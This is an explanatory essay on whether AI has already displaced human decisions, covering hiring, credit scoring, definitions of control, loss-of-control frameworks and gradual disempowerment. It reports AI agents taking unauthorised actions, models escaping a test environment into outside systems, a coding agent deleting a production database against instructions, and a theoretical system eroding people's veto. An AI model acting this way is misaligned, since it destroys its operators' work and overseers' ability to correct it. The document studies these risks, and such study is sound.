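# Has AI already displaced human decision-making, or is it still at an early stage?

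## What does it mean to say that AI has already taken over human decisions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank, recommend and choose in many settings where people once did so unaided. Writers disagree about how far this change has gone, often while looking at the same facts. Some hold that AI has already taken over important decisions from people, while others think that people have only begun to adopt a new tool and could still change course.

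A company might receive 400 applications for one job and use an AI system to read and rank them. A recruiter looks over the top ten, finds them sensible, and approves the shortlist. Formally, the recruiter chose whom to interview, but they never saw the other 390 applications. It is unclear whether the recruiter rejected those applicants by declining to open the full list or change the scoring, or whether the AI system rejected them and the recruiter's approval was only a formality.

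A *consequential decision* is a choice that substantially affects people's lives, rights or safety, or the direction of an institution or society. Choosing which job applicants to interview is one example. *Delegation* means letting someone or something else make such a choice while keeping the practical power to set the aims, overrule the result and end the arrangement. Employers delegated shortlisting to junior staff and agencies long before AI. *Displacement* means that a machine decides, or effectively settles, what a person used to decide, whether or not the person could still take the decision back. The two can overlap: a company that lets software pick its shortlist, checks the results and could drop the software next month has delegated the decision and also displaced the person who used to make it. If nobody there has time to read 390 applications, the company has less power to overrule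 the software than it appears to, and the arrangement is less clearly delegation.

The recruiter is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve an AI's proposal, or can stop it, before it takes effect. An *agent* is an AI system that can produce text and also take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. If the ranking system also sent the invitations, it would be an agent, and the company would have to decide whether anyone read them first. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the software company Salesforce that its AI could send emails a sales manager had not reviewed or approved.

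### Three positions

One position is that society has already crossed a *threshold* beyond which people could no longer recover control of consequential decisions even if they wanted to. (Control here means, roughly, the ability to set attainable goals, change them and reliably achieve them.) The English writer Samuel Butler made this strong claim about steam-age machinery in 1863. Mousicos (2026) makes a narrower claim in *Are We At Risk Of Letting AI Make Decisions?*, reporting that hackers run attack campaigns in which they make very few decisions themselves, and suggesting that in cybersecurity the shift to AI may already be under way. This claim covers only one field, and the hackers gave the decisions away on purpose and could presumably start making them again.

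The newspaper column *AI may not take over the world* (Hochman, 2026) comes closer to illustrating the strong claim. In it, a city hall asks an AI system called Solomon how to reduce traffic, and a ministry asks it how to reduce smoking. The answers work, so officials keep clicking "Accept", until the system is recommending a ban on driving and asking for people's messages and locations. A human stays in the loop throughout. The story is set in an imagined near future, so it describes how AI might take over human decisions but offers no evidence that it has.

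The rival position is that AI is at an *early stage*: it makes or shapes many decisions, but people can still overrule, redirect or withdraw it without intolerable consequences. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives one reason for thinking so. The driverless taxi company Waymo spent over a decade making its cars reliable inside small, easy areas such as suburban Phoenix before it opened the service to the public. Developers of AI agents, by contrast, released systems that are far more capable than reliable. Skorburg argues that this gap protects people, for now, against an AI system seizing power, since an agent that often fails at long tasks would probably fail at that one too. It would be a mistake to extend the argument beyond that risk.

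AI's unreliability guards against a takeover by AI, but it does much less to stop people from handing decisions over, because an unreliable ranking system can still determine who gets an interview. Skorburg recognizes this too, and worries most about employers rebuilding human work around what AI needs to be reliable.

Pessimists can also think that AI is at an early stage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that people could permanently lose influence as AI replaces humans in many small, individually reasonable steps, and describes this as something that could still happen. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) reports researchers saying that the time to prepare is now. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried, and treat AI as a "normal technology" that institutions absorb slowly.

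The heads of AI companies talk as if handing decisions to AI were still in the future and people could refuse to do it. Mousicos quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, saying that "people need to stay in control of the future", and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic saying that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea". *Unmitigated?* reproduces a statement from the data company Palantir that AI works best when it assists human decision-making rather than replacing it. These statements are about what ought to happen, and they come from firms with an interest in sounding reassuring. Mousicos objects that the same laboratories keep building systems to act with less supervision.

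A third position is that the question has no single answer, because control differs by group and by decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, provides some support for this position. The specialists rated AI's users, and members of the public whom AI decisions affect, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the study's 24 risks. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them. One specialist complained that the survey's categories blurred an important difference between a system's users and the people affected by those users' decisions, such as someone who fails to get a loan or a job because the system is biased.

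When software draws up a hiring shortlist, the employer can cancel the software, and the recruiter can at least open the full list of applicants. Rejected applicants can do neither, but they had no control over the shortlist when a human drew it up either. Saying that "humans have lost control of hiring" leaves out these differences.

### Four claims that people run together

People arguing about whether AI has "taken over" tend to conflate four claims: AI can do the work, AI does the work, AI makes the decision, and humans can no longer take the decision back.

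A trial on old applications could support the claim that AI can rank job applications, but finding out how widely it is used for this requires a count of employers. Whether the ranking settles the shortlist depends on the recruiters. A recruiter who regularly reorders the list is still deciding, but one who hasn't changed a name in a year may not be. Whether the company could go back to ranking applications without AI depends on things outside the software, such as whether anyone on the staff still knows how to screen applicants and what it would cost to hire people who do.

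People often use evidence for one claim to support another. Hochman reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told world leaders at Davos in 2026 that a knife cannot choose between chopping a salad and killing someone, whereas AI can make its own decisions. Even if Harari is right about what AI can do, that does not show how many decisions it makes or whether anyone could reclaim them. The later claims also do not always depend on the earlier ones. AI may settle decisions that it cannot make well, since an employer can let a poor ranking system settle every shortlist.

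Driverless taxis show that AI can displace human decision-making on a large scale in a way that people can still reverse. According to Skorburg, by June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. Software in these cars decides when to brake, a choice on which lives depend. Yet a regulator could withdraw the company's permit, and passengers could return to human drivers, though that would be somewhat less convenient and perhaps less safe.

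### What AI systems do in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing part of the research there, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. CBS News reports that new digital assistants for the general public appear almost daily, among them Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. Reliability still lags behind capability, and Skorburg argues that most people would usually do better with a dependable model than with the most powerful one. Agents have also taken actions that no person had chosen and their developers had not authorised. Hochman describes tests in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped an experimental environment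 and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in which models from Anthropic and Google also reached outside organisations. People discovered what had happened and could change the tests, so these cases do not show a lasting loss of control.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Butler's version appeared on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, as a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler treated machines as a form of life that was evolving much faster than animals, and expected them to replace humans as the dominant species. The letter is partly a joke, but it contains a real argument. Butler called for the destruction of all machines, and wrote that if readers found this impossible, this proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Servitude, in this argument, begins when people can no longer give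 up their machines. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a society that had destroyed most of its mechanical inventions in a revolution.

"Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, applied the argument to computers. Wiener worried that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. A program had already learned to beat its author at draughts, and he saw no reason to assume that people would understand what such a machine was doing in time to interfere. They could criticise its actions in principle, but the criticism might come too late. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The warning applied only to processes that move faster than their operators can respond.

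The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that technique as a whole had become autonomous and was no longer governed by human choice. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined that idea at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner focused on what large technical systems do to people's aims rather than on machines with wills of their own. He called this effect "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An employer does this on a small scale by rewriting a job description so that ranking software can score it. Without being overruled by anyone, the employer comes to want what the system can deliver.

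In the essay "What failure looks like" (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two future dangers of relying on machine learning. The first arises because training improves a system at whatever its developers can measure. It is easier to measure a fall in reported crime than a fall in actual crime, and easier to reward an adviser for persuading people than for helping them find out what is true. As institutions rely on such systems, Christiano argued, measured results may keep improving while people's real influence over the direction of society shrinks. The second danger is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. People would then come to depend on these systems until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once.

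The earlier warnings are only partly a reason to discount the latest one. Wiener and Christiano described conditions under which control would fail but did not say it had failed, so the passing of time alone does not refute them. Butler and Ellul did say it had failed. Butler's test arguably gave the right result, since no industrial country could have destroyed its machines without mass starvation. But people in those countries still chose their governments, spouses and employees. They could depend on machines and keep making these decisions because looms and steam engines do not make choices such as whom to hire.

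Past false alarms about dependence on technology are a good reason to doubt claims that AI has taken over when those claims rest on dependence alone, but they are a weak guide to systems that make the decisions themselves. They are also limited evidence about an irreversible event, since every warning before such an event looks premature until it occurs.

### How experts rated the risk in 2025

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which panel members give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Members needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible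 to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, be unable to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker. Among the panel's members, 127 (47 percent) claimed expertise in this risk, the third-highest number for any of the 24.

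The panel did not rank loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The lowest of these averaged 3.44 on the five-point scale, so loss of agency scored no higher than that. With pragmatic safeguards, the panel gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and gave five risks more than 10 percent. Loss of agency was not among those five, so its figure lies between roughly 5 and 10 percent. It was also not among the five risks that members most often named in their top three concerns, the last of which was named by 21.6 percent.

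| | Highest-rated risks | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity without new safeguards (1–5) | 3.44 to 3.49 for the top five | No higher than 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic safeguards | 11 to 12 percent for the top five | Roughly 5 to 10 percent |
| Share of panel naming it a top-three concern | 21.6 to 26.8 percent for the top five | No higher than 21.6 percent |

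Even the lower end of that range would be alarming if it were accurate. Saeri and colleagues caution that the panel consisted of risk specialists without a forecasting record, some of whom had volunteered, and that such experts often assign higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. However, the scale may understate this particular risk. Saeri and colleagues concede that a security disaster is easier to picture than a gradual social change. The ten kinds of harm on the scale include deaths, financial losses and damage to rights and democratic norms, but none measures who makes decisions. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to go by whichever kind of harm was worst. A society that peacefully let AI make most of its important decisions might therefore score low.

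In the written comments, one expert put the chance of catastrophe from this risk at 10 percent without new safeguards and 5 percent with them, citing gradual disempowerment. Another held the early-stage view with some urgency. This expert feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could "just turn it off", but thought the best chances to prevent this might fall within the next five years.

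The experts also disagreed about whose decision it is when a person defers to a machine. The one who gave the 10 percent figure held users primarily responsible and wanted them to think harder when they delegate. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their design choices determine how much autonomy users will have before anyone uses the system. In the shortlist example, the question is whether to blame the recruiter who clicked or the people who built the ranking system.

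## When have people lost control of a decision?

Whether the recruiter or the ranking software rejected the 390 unread applicants depends on what it means to control a decision. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control to AI seldom explain what control is before describing how it might be lost. They propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

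A goal here is any state of the world that someone wants. The definition leaves out goals that nobody could reliably reach, such as winning a lottery, and outcomes that would happen whatever people did, such as the sunrise. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context. An engineer can promise that a machine will work 95 percent of the time, but a government that wants popular policies has no such figure to aim at. This lets the definition apply to a household, a bank or a country, but it also means that two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether someone is in control.

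Chin and colleagues care more about whether people get what they set out to get than about control in the everyday sense, which is control over something, such as a car or a dog. A shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without directing any single sheep. Similarly, a manager who hands a task to software gives up control over the method but may gain control over the result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this to society as a whole, arguing that if AI systems had the right aims, handing decisions to them could increase people's effective control. The argument depends heavily on AI systems having those aims.

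### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, to list four things that anyone in control must have.

To control a decision, people must first be able to set goals and change them. A parliament too deadlocked to pass a bill cannot set goals until the deadlock ends. Failing to change a goal can do as much damage. A tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked can save the holiday by rebooking the flight, but will lose both by insisting on the planned route. AI can cause this failure when an organisation buys an expensive system built for one purpose, then wants to use it for another and cannot afford to redirect it.

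Control also requires someone to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then check the effect. This loop can break at any step. A bus company that cuts routes after studying only the users of its timetable app will overlook elderly passengers who do not have it. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars detected a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. A doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic, but it may reach the patient too late.

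The third requirement is that a system has a range of responses wide enough to match the range of disturbances it faces. Cyberneticists call this *requisite variety*, after a law Ross Ashby formulated in 1956. A heater that copes with ordinary winters may fail in a blizzard, either because it is too weak or because its owner capped its power to save fuel. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it shrank its workforce. Service on unusual cases then got worse, and the company admitted it had gone too far and resumed hiring.

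AI can also increase the number of disturbances. Fabricated evidence is easy to generate but takes a lot of work to check, so a large amount of it could overwhelm a court. The court would then lose some control even though no AI system had gained any.

Finally, the parts of an organisation must have goals that are aligned enough with those of the whole, though they need not share every goal. A delivery company has reason to care whether a driver wants to steal the parcels, but not whether the driver is learning the guitar. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff according to how many accounts each customer held, and staff set up fake accounts to raise the figure. Two booksellers on Amazon presumably wanted to sell the same book, but their pricing programs reacted to each other until it cost more than $23 million.

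The last two requirements conflict. A bank that forbids its loan officers to depart from a score will lend consistently, but it will also prevent them from correcting errors they might have caught when the score was wrong.

### Whose control, and at what level

On this account, whether humans are in control depends on which humans and which goal. If a driver steals a truckload of goods, the driver controls the truck, but the company that employs the driver has lost control of the delivery. Control also depends on the level of the goal. Chin and colleagues distinguish operational goals (get this parcel to this address), tactical goals, which support a wider plan, and strategic goals (stay profitable), and they place a person's or institution's ideals above all three. Some passengers on the *Titanic* lost their luggage and arrived late but survived, so they kept control of the goal that mattered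 most to them.

Chin and colleagues also define control formally. Someone is in control of a plausible goal *g* if they have at least one system *s* available that can reliably achieve it, where a "system" may be a machine, a staff or a set of rules. The definition applies to each goal separately, so a person can be in control of *g* without being in control of *h*, even if *h* is a step towards *g*. For example, a delivery company can make sure that parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver steers, because it can send another truck if one crashes. But if an earthquake stops most of the trucks, the operational failures add up to a strategic one, and the company can no longer make sure that parcels arrive on time.

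The hardest case is humanity as a whole, which has no board and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues define humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Their example is the ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, in which humanity noticed a problem, decided what to do and intervened. Such cases are rare, so it is hard to say how much of this kind of control humanity had before AI.

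### Control as oversight of an AI system

Official definitions of loss of control are mostly about control over the AI itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes models going so far beyond their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the undesired outcomes.

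These definitions are similar, but whether loss of control "has already happened" can depend on which one is used. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The event arguably counts as a loss of control under the EU's Code, since the company had failed to direct the agent reliably. It does not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition.

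*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a failure in which the company that builds a model can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour. The paper treats this as separate from alignment, because strong enough safeguards might control even a system with the wrong aims. It also uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system evades or resists oversight. In the passive kind, competition or trust leads people to hand over important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The paper covers only the active kind, so its conclusions have little bearing on ranked job applications or credit scores.

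The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes a stricter view. He argues that people have already lost control when they fully delegate a decision, because a system acting on its own idea of what they would approve of no longer follows their commands. This seems too strict for most workplaces, where whoever delegates a task can usually still overrule the result.

Definitions based on oversight have the practical advantage that an engineer can test whether a shutdown command works. But a perfectly obedient system passes every such test, no matter how many decisions people have stopped making for themselves.

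### How bad, how lasting, and what kind of power

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A *deviation* does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, such as human extinction. To build the scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. They drew the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

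The scale works better for disasters than for gradual change. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. As a result, their graph cannot show an outcome that is mild but permanent. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. If people slowly and permanently gave up many small decisions, with no great financial loss, the change would rank very low on the scale.

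In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales instead classifies disempowerment by the sort of power people would lose. *Domination* means that someone else holds illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach's power over a team is legitimate because the players have consented to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the power to build a good life, for example because they cannot get food, shelter or company. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

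Bales separates power over others from the power to do things. One person can gain the power to do things without making anyone else less powerful. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. A more capable AI system therefore does not automatically leave people with less power, although it might if it took resources they needed or came to direct what they did. Bales is writing about future AI systems that seize power for their own ends, but the three outcomes could also happen without such systems.

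### A bank that follows a score

Suppose a bank's board wants to lend to local businesses and keep its losses from unpaid loans below 3 percent. An AI system from an outside supplier scores each application. Loan officers may override the score with a written justification, but they rarely do. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the answer to whether someone has lost control differs for each person involved.

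| | Goal | Before the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Lend to the applicants they judge sound | Could usually do so, within the bank's rules | Has mostly lost control of individual loans |
| Board | Support local businesses and limit losses | Could do so by instructing officers | Still in control if the four requirements hold |
| Applicant | Get a loan | Could not decide, but could try to persuade an officer | Still cannot decide, and has nobody to persuade |
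| Supplier | Sell a score that predicts repayment | Not involved | In control of how the score works |

The board's position is the least certain. It may vote to lend more to new businesses and then learn that the supplier needs two years to adjust the score. The bank also never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so a score that rejects good customers can look successful. In a recession unlike anything in the data, the bank would need officers who can still assess a loan by hand. And a system that aims only to avoid unpaid loans may steer money away from the new businesses the board wants to support, because they are risky. If enough of these failures occurred, the board would lose control of lending policy while keeping formal authority over it, even if the software carried out every instruction.

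The applicant has lost something smaller, the chance to explain a bad year to a person who might make an exception. The loss grows if every bank in town buys the same score. Chin and colleagues warn that when many institutions rely on a few similar models, they make the same mistakes, instead of the varied mistakes that many people would make. A rejected applicant could once have tried another bank, where a different officer might have approved the loan. With a common score, the second bank will probably reject the applicant too, although both banks' boards still control their own lending.

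Under the definitions based on oversight, nobody here has lost control, because the supplier can adjust the system and the bank can switch it off. A passive loss of control would begin if the decisions became too opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. If the system wrongly rejected a batch of applicants and the bank corrected the error, it would count as a deviation at most on Stix and colleagues' scale.

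Credit scoring fits some of Bales's categories better than others. If anyone dominates the applicants, it is the bank, because the software does not seek power and the bank had power over applicants before buying it. Someone who cannot start a business or buy a home because every lender turns them away is incapacitated to some degree. No one is disenfranchised, because people still decide what the bank is for.

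### Did people have control in the first place?

A sceptic may reply that the applicant, like most people, never had much control to lose. Even if most of a country's citizens wanted a company to switch off a data centre, they could not reliably make this happen, and certainly not quickly, because property rights, courts and legislative procedure stand in the way, often for good reason. Wealthy people and large companies had outsized influence over governments long before AI. If control means that the public gets what it wants from markets, bureaucracies and states, the public did not have it in 2010 or 1950 either.

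Some theorists go further and doubt that anyone controls such systems. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They call control a collapsing "fantasy" and recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company does much the same when it offers drivers a bonus for punctuality. Giving up the word "control" would also make it harder to distinguish who can steer an institution from who cannot.

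The public never controlled bureaucracies and banks, as the sceptic points out, but the people who staffed them could listen to a plea, bend a rule or refuse an order. We should compare the public's influence now with the influence it used to have, which could shrink even though it was limited. An applicant with a one-in-ten chance of persuading an officer is worse off when that chance falls to zero.

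This reply is right up to a point but, among other weaknesses, it overlooks how unequally people were treated in the past. Before a federal law of 1974, many American lenders refused to give a married woman credit without her husband's signature. A score that ignored sex and marital status would have been better for her than the loan officer's discretion. Whether people have lost influence may therefore depend on which people and which year one considers.

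Another weakness is that hardly anyone measured how much influence people used to have. Banks kept records of loans, but not of how often a persuasive applicant changed an officer's mind. AI's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes, since lenders were using simple statistical scores decades before today's AI. Bales avoids picking a year by referring to the influence humanity "would otherwise have" had, but this requires a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. So the reply shows that people had some influence to lose, but not how much they have lost or how much of the loss is due to AI.

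### Why a loss of control need not be a threshold

Chin and colleagues say that loss of control is nothing new and does not require superintelligent machines. "People miss trains. Companies damage goods. Governments lose elections." These all count as losses of control under their definition, because someone set a reasonable goal and failed to achieve it. By the same definition, AI has already caused some people, including the loan officer, to lose control of some decisions. This conclusion is almost certainly true, but it is weak, because under a definition that includes missed trains, people have lost control in every period of history.

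The claim that society has crossed a threshold is much stronger, because it rules out recovery. A driver whose truck skids on a wet road loses control for a moment, but may regain it and still arrive on time. Chin and colleagues therefore think the most important question about a failure is whether it is recoverable. They compare this to stability in mathematics, which concerns whether a disturbance to a system dies away or keeps growing.

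Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar test to delegation. They argue that disempowerment would be permanent only if people had lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet that test, they argue, because people may still have the right to decide, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

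The bank is far from that point as long as its board can cancel the contract, its officers can still judge a loan, and a regulator can order changes. Klarna could reverse its policy because there were still people to hire. AI has so far caused recoverable losses of control, but later ones may not be recoverable, because each recovery depends on having such alternatives when the system fails.

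## How could a threshold be crossed, and where would it lie?

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society might lose the sort of alternative that let Klarna recover, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI removes this need. Institutions that keep humans in place anyway are then at a competitive disadvantage. As people lose influence in the economy, they also lose it in the state and in culture, and each loss worsens the others until nobody can reverse the process. The argument fails if any one of these steps is wrong, and critics have disputed most of them.

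### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that an unplanned kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because they have earned money by doing something others wanted, and because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, even if those workers don't care about the buyer. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, workers' share of output had stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

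Some evidence comes from *rentier states*, countries whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources. These governments have little need to tax their citizens, the citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and invested in schooling, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

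However, institutions have often treated people terribly while needing them. Slave plantations, for example, depended entirely on the people they held. Rich democracies also spend large sums on pensioners, whose labour they do not need. A defender of the premise can answer that dependence limits harm without preventing it, since even very bad governments have seldom killed a large share of the population they relied on. The defender can add that pensioners vote and have children who work. Norway is harder to explain because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlive some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, and no country has yet shown what a government does when it needs nobody. The premise is probably partly true, but nobody knows to what extent.

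### Who holds power when machines earn the money?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines could not do. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to work out, but AI can increasingly decide what to work out and then do it. If AI came to do nearly all mental work better than people, most money would no longer reach people as wages. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people grow richer but their share of the economy shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

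The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people can lose their wages without losing their power. Humans own the machines, and AI advisers could invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from more copies would push pay down to roughly the cost of the computing power, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%. The essay predicts extreme inequality, with a small number of people on top, but not the disempowerment of every human.

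One reply is that owning today's assets does not guarantee owning tomorrow's. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that feudal aristocrats owned nearly all the land, which was most of the capital, and still lost their dominance to entrepreneurs in new industries during the Industrial Revolution. Ordinary savers may also be unable to buy the best investments. When Trammell discussed this problem in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but American workers could not do so with their retirement savings. Defenders of the ownership argument answer that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as they restrict people, so the money would go to well-connected humans rather than to machines.

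Another reply is that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. A worker whose savings are stolen can keep earning, but someone who lives on dividends or government payments has nothing to fall back on if they stop. In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit adds that people may not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objects to the comparison because Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. If AI systems displaced human rulers like that, it would look much more like an ordinary violent takeover than a quiet drift.

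The ownership argument seems to refute the claim that everyone must lose influence once wages disappear, but it doesn't show that people without much property would keep theirs. Trammell concludes that if AI automated all work and made the world stable enough for fortunes to last, a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been. If only a few thousand owners could still change course, the threshold would have been crossed for most people.

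### Does competition force people to hand decisions over?

A firm that makes a person check every decision is slower than a rival that does not. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for software. Kulveit and colleagues add a less obvious pressure, which they call *anticipatory disinvestment*. If people expect AI to do a job within a few years, fewer train for it and fewer employers pay for training. The human alternative gets worse before AI takes over the job, which makes AI look like the better choice.

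Competition can also hurt firms that replace people too early, as Klarna found. It favours AI only where AI does the job better once a firm counts all the costs, including the cost of errors. This premise therefore depends on AI becoming reliable as well as capable, and it will hold in some occupations long before others.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the leaders in AI would have reason to coordinate. A few countries and companies lead, so perhaps several dozen people control what happens. The essay asks why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, especially if honest AI advisers told them where they were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation.

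Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that people who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. They add that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI systems take over, and that each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Kulveit also doubts that several dozen people control these organisations. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it, and that an AI system that faithfully served the institution might act against that person.

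This disagreement is partly about facts nobody has yet. Governments cooperated to protect the ozone layer, but the chemicals they banned had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage. In the race between AI companies, leaders who say they would prefer to slow down seem to find it hard.

People could also lose control without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a single AI system that has no rivals and aims to promote human welfare. The system counts people's power to overrule it as a drawback. If its measure of welfare attaches only a small penalty to eroding that power, the system does best by eroding it, and people keep a veto that no longer has any effect. This result is theoretical and does not show that any existing system behaves this way. If it is right, an agreement to stop competing would not be enough to keep people in control.

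### Do the losses reinforce one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can pass between the economy, the state and culture whether or not it benefits people, so voters may not rescue workers and a healthy culture may not restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that grows rich by replacing staff with AI can likewise lobby for rules that make it easier to replace more of them.

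A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments cover basic needs, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If that state also relies on AI for its police and army, it has less to fear from protests and no longer needs officers who might refuse an order.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with the communities that held it. AI systems that could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves would remove this limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes another way small individual changes could add up. A person working with an AI system may produce work that reflects different values than they would express alone. If such teams are faster or more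 capable than people working unaided, they will win contracts even if their work reflects different values, and more economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values.

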